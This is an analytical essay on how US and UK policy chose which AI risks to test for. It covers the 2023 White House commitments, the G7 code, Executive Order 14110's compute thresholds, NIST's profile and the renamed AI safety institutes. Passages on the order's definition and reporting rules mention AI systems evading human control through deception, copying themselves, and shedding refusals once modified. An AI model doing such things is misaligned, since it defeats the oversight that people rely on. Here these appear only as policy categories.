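On 12 September 2023 the administration announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability had also made commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) has the same phrase about biosecurity and cybersecurity, again followed by broader societal effects. These companies had little in common. Adobe, for example, is best known for image-editing software, while Nvidia designs chips. The White House was evidently setting a common standard for the industry and did not try to match the risks to each company's products.

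The White House said it had consulted 20 governments on the commitments, and it presented them as a complement to Japan's work in the G7, a group of seven large democracies. The G7's leaders agreed a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a summary by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). On the same day, Biden signed his executive order on AI, which reused the July list. The G7's code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists the July risks in the same order, with some additions.

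| White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Adds nuclear risks and mentions non-state actors, such as terrorist groups |
| Cyber capabilities, with a note on their use in defence | Calls them "offensive" but keeps the note on defence |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Presents these as risks to health and safety, and adds interference with critical infrastructure |
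| Models copying themselves | Adds models training other models |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Adds risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of privacy and data-protection law |
| No entry | Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation |
| No entry | Events that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community |

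Several phrases in the G7 text are almost identical to the July commitments, including those about lowering "barriers to entry" for weapons and about useful defensive applications. The G7's drafters must have worked from the July text or an earlier draft of it, so the shared order doesn't reflect two independent judgements that weapons and hacking matter most. The G7's additions are better evidence of what other governments wanted. They include disinformation, which Washington had left off its list for testing.

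The G7 asked for slightly less than the White House had. It asked organisations to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate", and its code contains no capability threshold. Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights, but they decide for themselves when a system does any of these things. The first public reports under the code came out in April 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that took part.

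## What did Executive Order 14110 mean by a dual-use foundation model?

The executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 made part of the July promises a legal duty by requiring companies training the largest models to report on them to the government. The order called these models "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Officials knew the term "dual use" from both export control and biology.

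In American export control, a dual-use item is a civilian product that could also help an army, a terrorist or a weapons programme. For example, a machine tool that shapes jet engine parts might also shape parts for uranium centrifuges. The Commerce Department lists such items by their technical specifications, such as how precisely a machine cuts, and exporters need a licence to send them to certain countries. Officials can easily check these specifications, which serve as a proxy for danger, but can't tell from them what a particular buyer intends.

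The order was linked to export control in practice as well as in its wording. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, companies sent their reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The reports were likely to help the department refine those controls or add new ones for AI, according to a 2023 commentary on the legal site Mondaq.

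### The definition, clause by clause

Section 3(k), in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), begins with four features of the model:

- It learns from "broad data", such as a large part of the web, rather than from records on one subject.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, without people labelling the right answers.
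- It has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts.
- It works in a wide range of contexts.

Large chatbots fit this description, but AlphaFold 2 and the drug-design software that Urbina's team redirected do not, because each is built for only one kind of task.

The fifth condition is that the model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes on the order, Paul Scharre explains why the condition covers models that could easily be modified. A company may spend tens of millions of dollars training a model, but other people can often modify it for a few hundred dollars and train away its refusals. For the same reason, the definition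 considers a model's underlying ability and includes models whose developers have added safeguards.

The definition then gives only three examples of such tasks. The words "such as" leave the list open, so an official could have argued that mass fraud, for example, threatens the national economy.

The first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, at any stage from design to use. This is a demanding standard of uplift. Saving an amateur a few hours of reading would hardly count as substantial, and help for a state's own weapons scientists falls outside the example. The example includes nuclear weapons, which the White House had omitted in July.

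The second is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. Writing phishing emails, GPT-4's best hacking skill, would not qualify. This part of the definition omits July's note about useful defensive applications, but Biden addressed them in section 4.3. There he told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects within 180 days, in which AI such as language models would help find and repair flaws in government software. These projects would use much the same ability that made a model reportable.

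The third is allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, took this to mean AI systems themselves evading control. A footnote in its *Glossary* calls the danger an "as-yet speculative risk". It would probably require abilities that known systems lacked and wider permissions than people were giving them.

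Scharre thought all three risks were "somewhat speculative", though the best models had shown early signs of the abilities involved. OpenAI's tests support his view, since GPT-4 had fallen short in all three areas. So the definition described a kind of model that nobody had yet shown to exist.

Some agencies later used the term more loosely. In the same glossary, NTIA treats "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, quoted only the first four features of the definition in a footnote to a 2024 document. Used this way, the term covers any large general model, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous.

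### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering, and the results of red-teaming. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

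The order required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until NIST did so, companies had to report their red-teaming results on four subjects. The table compares these subjects with the July list and with the three examples in the definition.

| Commitments of July 2023 | Examples in the definition | Interim list of results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | CBRN weapons, for non-experts | Biological weapons, for non-state actors |
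| Cyber capabilities, with a note on their use in defence | Powerful automated attacks on a wide range of targets | Finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | None | Use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" |
| Models copying themselves | Evasion of human control, a related danger | Self-replication or propagation |
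| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | None | None |

The interim list follows the sequence of the July list and leaves out its last item. The third entry is oddly worded, but it more likely refers to tool use than to online propaganda, because the matching July entry is about tools and the executive order defines AI partly by its ability to influence "real or virtual environments".

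The drafters also narrowed the first entry to biological weapons without giving a reason, although their definition covers all of CBRN. In section 4.4, on CBRN threats, the order again puts "a particular focus on biological weapons". Bill Drexel of CNAS connected this section with Amodei's warning to the Senate about biology. In Drexel's view, it remained to be seen whether Amodei was right, but the government was at least taking the threat very seriously.

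The interim list covers only the results of tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no biology tests would have had none to send. The law firm Covington & Burling's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) nevertheless summarised the order as requiring red-teaming. The lack of a testing requirement may have mattered little in practice, since fifteen companies had by then promised the White House to do such tests.

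Companies also did not need permission to release a model. Scharre noted that the order did not specify what would happen if officials thought a company's safety measures were inadequate. Like the July commitments, section 4.2 contains no capability threshold.

### The thresholds in numbers

The Commerce Department could not collect reports without knowing which models they should cover. The order told it to work out technical conditions with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. In the meantime, the duty applied to two groups of models, which the order separated by the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

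- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA, with more than 10²³ operations

Administration officials said they had set the first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to catch future systems and leave out existing ones, according to CNAS. According to leaked information, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre added that the computation behind large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, it would grow fivefold in about 23 months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a model would have reached the threshold around July 2024.

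The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one and two hundred times lower than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The order also set a threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, which Tim Fist of CNAS estimated would take about 50,000 of the best chips then available. Running at 30% of its maximum, which he called typical, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 39 days and the biological one in 56 minutes.

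Fist thought the lower threshold made "a lot of sense", because specialist biology models were a fairly clear way for someone to do great harm in the near term. His example was Urbina's experiment, the best-known case of a specialist model turned to weapons. But neither threshold would have covered Urbina's software. The biological threshold would not have applied however much computing power the company had used, because the software worked with the structures of chemicals such as nerve agents, not with biological sequences. And a small company's drug-design program was never going to reach the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

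Lawyers disagreed about whether a model above a threshold also had to be dangerous for the order to cover it. The law firm Covington read the order as covering only models that both posed a "serious risk" and met the technical conditions. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, observed in *The AI Executive Order* that the interim conditions do not expressly require a model to be a dual-use foundation model.

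Morrison Foerster's reading better explains the biological threshold. A model trained mainly on DNA has not learned from broad data and is not useful in a wide range of contexts, so under Covington's reading the threshold would cover almost nothing. Morrison Foerster's reading also suits a rule about training plans, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Under either reading, few companies had anything to report at first, although a White House spokesperson had told *MIT Technology Review* that the mandate would apply to all future commercial models in the country.

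### Did a defence law shape the list?

The order's opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before it mentions national security. But the order did not include any of these four harms among the results that companies had to report, and left them largely to existing law and other agencies. For example, it told the Attorney General to coordinate work on civil rights and the Labor Department to work on AI's effects on employees.

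One possible reason is the law behind section 4.2. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, Title I of the Act lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts, and Title III lets him subsidise the production of critical goods. Title VII includes a power to gather information from companies, for example about the country's industrial capacity. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Biden used this power and not the much stronger one in Title I.

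Even this use of the Defense Production Act was open to challenge. The Lawfare commentary argued that governing frontier models under Title VII ran counter to the marginal role Congress had intended for that title. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that an order driven by concern about "societal harms" drew its reporting powers from a Cold War law on national defence. The Federation of American Scientists warned that courts might strike down this use of the Act. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, suggests a closer fit, describing Title VII as a set of tools for the "national security innovation base".

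With that much legal doubt, government lawyers had good reason to ask only for results that obviously bore on defence. A company could more easily have challenged a demand for bias scores in court. But this is an inference, and the statute can't be the whole explanation. The White House had already put societal risks last in July, when it was asking for voluntary promises and needed no statute. The definition in section 3(k) names no societal harm either, although Biden did not need the Defense Production Act to define a term. Section 4.2 is also meant to ensure "safe, reliable, and effective AI", and a determined lawyer could have argued that a badly biased model is none of these.

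The shortage of other legal powers probably mattered more. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys laws that the government might use without going back to Congress, and lists the Defense Production Act and the export-control regulations among the most promising. It concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. Civil-rights law applies mostly to the employers, landlords and lenders who use a model, so it gave the White House no obvious way to demand test results from the developer. A president who wanted to compel AI companies without a new law therefore had to do it largely on security grounds.

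### The Energy Department and NIST

Section 4.1(b) of the order also gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan and build tools for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to detect outputs that might represent "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". The department also had to develop safeguards and prepare for systems slightly more capable than those that existed at the time.

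Nuclear threats come first in this list, though the interim reporting rules omit them. The most likely reason is the department's expertise. It runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so its staff can judge whether a model's answer comes close to classified knowledge, which private companies mostly can't do. OpenAI's weapons-related tests of GPT-4 had given no particular reason for alarm about nuclear weapons. The department's ability to do the testing seems to have influenced the choice of risks more than any new finding did.

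NIST had a broader task. Section 4.1(a) told it to write a companion for generative AI to its existing guide on managing AI risks, and to start work on evaluating harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". It published the companion in July 2024, with use by companies voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), often called the Generative AI Profile, describes twelve risks:

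- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation (confident false statements)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, including over-reliance and emotional attachment
- information integrity, including disinformation
- information security, including cyberattacks
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
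- value chain and component integration (faulty or untraceable parts from suppliers)

CBRN weapons come first only because NIST listed the risks alphabetically. NIST suggested that organisations might allocate resources according to how severe and likely each harm was.

NIST said it had included only risks with some existing empirical evidence and had left out speculative ones that might arise in future systems. It therefore omitted evasion of human control, the third example in Biden's definition. CBRN weapons meet this criterion less clearly. NIST reported that, in recent research, language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning biological attacks, and it stressed that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. Its concern was mostly about what AI may do "in the future", and it added that specialist design tools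 might go beyond what chatbots can offer.

The government therefore had two lists of risks under one order. NIST's list was voluntary and included bias, disinformation and privacy alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The list for compulsory reporting left out bias, disinformation and privacy.

### Dangerous effects and computing power

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab think the order measured the wrong thing. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), they argue that American policy came to assume that AI's danger to national security grows with the computing power used in training. They call the order's reasoning "effects-motivated" but its trigger "input-oriented". Biden justified the rules by what a model might help people do, such as build a weapon, but applied them according to how much computing power was used to train it.

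They trace the idea to research showing that models improve fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data. Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at CSET, described data, algorithms and computing power as an "AI triad". He argued that the United States' lasting advantage was in computing power, because few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of such chips according to their processing power and connection speed. A year later the order applied a similar measure to models.

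Section 4.2(c) of the order, on foreign customers, gives the clearest support for their criticism. It told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department found a better test, the order treated any model as having "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the size limit, without requiring anyone to check whether the model could hack anything. Fist saw that this rule was also easy to avoid, because a customer could rent a cluster half that size and train the same model in about 77 days instead of 39.

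The definition in Section 3(k) requires high performance at dangerous tasks. The order used computing power as an interim trigger for reporting. Gupta and Reddie write that the order identified frontier models by size and computing power instead of assessing what they could do at particular tasks, a criticism that fits the reporting trigger better than the definition. The order also told the Commerce Department to revise the trigger, which Scharre considered an answer to the common complaint that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

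Computing power was also a practical starting point because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but can only guess what the finished model will be able to do. Companies only had to report models above the threshold, so including a harmless one by mistake did little damage.

Missing a dangerous model could be much more serious. Gupta and Reddie list several examples that a computing threshold would not catch. Ukraine's army runs models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. A dataset of Chinese origin was assembled to train a program to identify radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with American export controls.

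The first two examples are weak evidence against Biden's order, which was meant to address the risk of general models helping amateurs, not armies building weapons. DeepSeek is more relevant because if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, a dangerous general model could stay below 10²⁶ operations and nobody would have to report it.

The separate biological threshold suggests that the drafters recognized that a small model could be dangerous in one field. They set this threshold a thousand times lower than the general one without explaining why they chose that factor, and they still based it on computing power.

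Gupta and Reddie would instead classify a system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it could cause harm as it is or with trivial changes. They want regulators to check this with continually updated tests. Their definition includes psychological harm, such as targeted propaganda on a scale meant to incite violence. A rule based on effects might have brought disinformation back into the security category, where GPT-4's strong results would have made it hard to ignore. Such a rule would also have required reliable tests for each kind of harm, and in October 2023 NIST had not yet written even the guidance on how to run them.

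### Who drafted the reporting rules?

In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND Corporation staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order and had been particularly involved in section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated this in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz said Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND helped draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

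RAND's funding made this controversial. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long worked on catastrophic risks from AI and biology. According to *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published shortly before the order, the foundation gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. The three grants total $26 million, and Matheny could decide how to spend all of it.

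Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee the company. CNAS, whose staff supplied much of the expert comment on the order, had also received several grants from the foundation, including one in 2020 specifically for Scharre.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told *Politico* in October that the grants did not affect its recommendations and that strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He called Matheny a financially disinterested trustee. He also denied that work on catastrophic risks distracted lawmakers from present ones, saying analysts could discuss both. But Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the foundation's network would distract from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that licences for advanced AI would entrench the leading companies.

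Section 4.2 supports part of Raji's complaint, since it omits all the harms she named. It gives much less support to Cruz's main accusation that section 4 was a plan to control speech. The interim list covers misinformation only if its phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" is read to include it, which is an unlikely reading.

RAND can't have introduced the four reporting subjects through its drafts of the order, because they had already appeared in the same sequence in the July commitments. It might have influenced the decision to make reporting compulsory, the thresholds, or the removal of the fifth subject. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had circulated a more ambitious plan for licensing advanced AI. Hiday said the plan was not final, and Alstott said it was not a RAND report. Biden chose to require reports but not licences, which is some evidence that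 the White House did not simply adopt what people at RAND wanted. That choice also weakens the worry about entrenchment, because reporting would burden a new company far less than licensing.

Similar questions arose later about Buchanan, who left CSET for the White House. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Matheny, then a White House official, had hired Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding.

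Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that such ties do not prove donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

The documents concern Buchanan's appointment, and the newspaper credits him with the restriction on chip exports, but none of them shows who wrote section 4. CSET published his argument for controlling computing power in 2020, so other experts had three years to challenge it before the order set its thresholds.

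## How did government AI institutes choose what to test?

Executive Order 14110 relied on companies to test their own models and report the results. While American officials were drafting it, Britain was building a government team to do the testing. The United States soon founded its own institute.

### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an expert group, the Foundation Model Taskforce, to help the country adopt safe AI. On 7 September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected the group's role in evaluating systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security".

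The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples of such risks in its first progress report, published the same day. A model that got better at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and one that got better at biology could increase biosecurity threats. These were predictions about later models, and the report contained no test results to support them. When Ian Hogarth arrived as the Taskforce's chair in June, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience.

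Three of the first seven members of the Taskforce's advisory board held national-security posts: the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals-intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were two AI researchers, a family doctor and the prime minister's representative for a coming AI summit. The Taskforce said it had brought in security officials because several of the risks touched on national security. By its own account, then, it had the risks in mind before it picked the advisers, though a board that included the head of GCHQ was unlikely to steer the work away from cyberattacks.

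Many of the Taskforce's outside experts had also worked on the American side. In its second report, at the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed 11 partner organisations. They included RAND; Gryphon Scientific, whose chair had taken the test tubes to the White House; and ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4's ability to copy itself. Britain's early interest in biology is therefore weak evidence that its government reached the same view independently. The Taskforce also recruited for other subjects. It hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on machine-learning ethics at Twitter, to help evaluate effects on society.

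On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and agreed a joint statement. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks from frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about its power to amplify disinformation. The White House had left disinformation off its testing list in July. Bias and privacy appear in an earlier paragraph about AI in general, which describes all the issues it lists as "critically important". China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia signed the declaration, so concern about hacking and biology extended beyond Washington and its allies. The declaration did not commit the signatories to run any particular test.

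### From four areas to two kinds of misuse

Britain turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the summit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed four likely areas for the institute's early tests: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The first area covered cybercrime, biology, chemistry and the acquisition of weapons, but also persuasion and large-scale disinformation. The second covered bias, privacy, discrimination and effects on democracy.

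Three months later, in its first published approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) kept four headings but reduced misuse to two subjects, "chemical and biological capabilities, and cyber offense capabilities". It wrote that these could cause large-scale harm if left unchecked, but did not explain who had reached that conclusion or how. It dropped disinformation from the list and moved persuasion to the heading on autonomous systems, treating it as something a model might do on its own.

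The institute's published general criterion was to start with risks that were "significant and plausible" and for which it had expertise, either in-house or through a partner. The need for expertise probably mattered a good deal, because the institute had about two dozen researchers. It already had Gryphon for biology and the security firm Trail of Bits for hacking. The availability of specialists therefore helped determine what it tested, along with the size of the risk.

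The institute's early research gave some support to both subjects. It asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, a good reason to expect more knowledgeable models. Its comparison with ordinary web search was less alarming, because in many cases the two gave users broadly the same level of information. Chatbots could sometimes coach a user through a problem, which a search engine could not, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

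On hacking, experts at Trail of Bits judged that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but they did not compare this with how people performed without a model. The institute's example from this work was a convincing fake social-media profile that someone could use to spread disinformation. The institute no longer included disinformation in its list of misuse risks.

The same document reports a study of bias in which researchers asked a model to play the part of a friend and recommend careers for teenagers they described. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%. The study measured unfair treatment directly, whereas the biology questions measured knowledge that someone might later misuse. Bias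 therefore had the stronger claim to be tested if judged by direct evidence of harm, but not if judged by severity. The institute presented this case as an example, so the gap may be larger than in its other comparisons.

In May 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The tests covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and the strength of safeguards, with no separate category for societal impacts. That month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in *Safety first?* that the government's approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted AI tested in particular settings, together with each sector's regulators, and legal powers to replace the voluntary arrangement. A financial regulator might, for instance, check how a model treats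 people applying for loans. This approach would have left more room to examine bias than general tests of what a model can do.

### Why Britain dropped "safety" from the name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

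| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Approach to evaluations, February 2024 | Announcement of the new name, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed, with weapons acquisition in general | One of two subjects under misuse | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | The other subject under misuse | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed under autonomous systems | Not listed, though Kyle raised it later that month |
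| Persuasion | Listed | Only as something autonomous systems might do | Not listed |
| Disinformation | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Privacy | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Bias | Listed | Not listed, but the institute published a study of it | Ruled out as a focus |
| Fraud | Only cybercrime | Not listed | Listed |
| Child sexual abuse images | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) added that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". He was partly right, since misuse had come first in every British list and the May 2024 results had already left out bias. But the founding paper had promised tests for bias and discrimination, and the institute had put an Oxford professor, Chris Summerfield, in charge of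 work on societal impacts. The mention of freedom of speech is stranger, because the institute had never listed it as a subject for testing. Ministers may have wanted to reassure the new American administration, which saw some AI safety policies as censorship.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained the decision by citing a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. He also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no survey. He said his department would deal with bias through other projects, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce it.

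The trend was a good reason to do more security testing, but it was irrelevant to whether bias still needed testing. Division of labour was the stronger argument for dropping bias, since an institute with links to the defence science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre would do its most distinctive work on weapons and hacking. But Kyle did not say who would test unreleased models for bias instead. The AI Security Institute has since left his old department. Its government web page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, with a mission to study "the risks posed by advanced AI" in general.

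### The American division of labour

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with it on research and testing, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute also wrote guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CSIS explains that the updated version takes a "marginal-risk" approach, meaning developers should measure uplift. Developers could measure uplift for fraud or harassment as well as for weapons.

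The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), signed on 24 October, was more specific about what the government should test. It made the institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models, and divided the tests between agencies by subject and secrecy.

| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
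| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | National Security Agency (NSA), which runs signals intelligence |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | A pilot project at the Energy Department, with a plan drawn up jointly with Homeland Security and the institute |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute | Not assigned |
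| Privacy, bias, free expression and personal safety | AI Safety Institute, "as appropriate" | Not assigned |

The memorandum also covered societal harms, but with weaker instructions than for weapons and cyberattacks. Within 180 days the institute had to seek at least two unreleased models and test whether they could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models that could. Biden set no such deadline for a bias test. He also asked the institute for guidance on how to "measure" a model's usefulness for weapons and hacking, but only on how to "address" societal risks such as harassment and impersonation. A developer could address harassment with a complaints policy, but would have to test a model to measure its usefulness for weapons.

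Every deadline for these tests fell after Biden left office in January 2025. The earliest, for the NSA and the Energy Department, was 21 February. The memorandum reliably shows what his administration wanted, but not how much of the testing took place.

### What a company cannot test alone

In its founding paper, DSIT claimed that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because such evaluations require access to very sensitive knowledge. Nuclear weapons are the best example. If a model answers a question about warhead design, an engineer at an AI company can check the answer against published physics, but can't verify any secret details. Someone with the necessary clearance could verify them, but could not lawfully give the company the correct answer. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects such information as "restricted data".

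Biden gave this work to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. He asked it to build facilities that could run automated tests and human red-teaming, using restricted data where necessary. The department had to complete its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it at the right level of classification. It also had to report whether any findings required action to keep restricted data from getting out.

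Anthropic had begun working with the NNSA some months before the memorandum. From April 2024, the agency's specialists questioned a Claude model in a classified setting to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The two later built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The agency supplied indicators of risk, which Anthropic turned into software without receiving the secrets behind them. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much the model could help a weapons programme, and the public cannot check the classified findings.

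Testing whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons is difficult partly because the tests could look like weapons development. A realistic test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could itself involve steps towards making one. Biden asked officials to plan safeguards so that nobody would mistake even the government's own tests for "offensive capability development". A company doing similar experiments without official backing would be much more open to that suspicion.

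But many useful tests don't require secret information. SecureBio wrote the virology questions that OpenAI uses, and private security firms test models' hacking skills. In October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risk models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem came from a partnership with the government centre. So DSIT's claim is too broad for chemistry and cyber, though a government may add intelligence about particular attackers.

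On the published evidence, Britain's choice of what to test had more to do with the available partners and the possible scale of harm than with secrecy. Britain has nuclear weapons and the secrets that go with them, yet its institute's published approach covers chemical, biological and cyber risks and omits nuclear ones. Other officials may run nuclear tests without announcing them.

The Taskforce also argued for government testing on the grounds that companies should not be "marking their own homework". This is persuasive, but it applies equally to bias and factual errors, where developers also have a commercial interest in good scores. It therefore does not justify beginning with weapons.

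### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department still told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

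Those three had come first on Biden's list for the institute in October 2024. The new statement no longer mentioned tests for bias, privacy or models acting on their own, and it added work on foreign AI, including hidden "backdoors" in rivals' systems and the state of international competition. The word "demonstrable" fits cyber risks well, since a tester can watch a model break into a computer, but it fits biological risks less well, given the minimal uplift that NIST itself had reported in July 2024.

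Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The main test subjects were consistent with MacKenzie's reading, but the centre also had to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, a purpose closer to the shift Carvao described.

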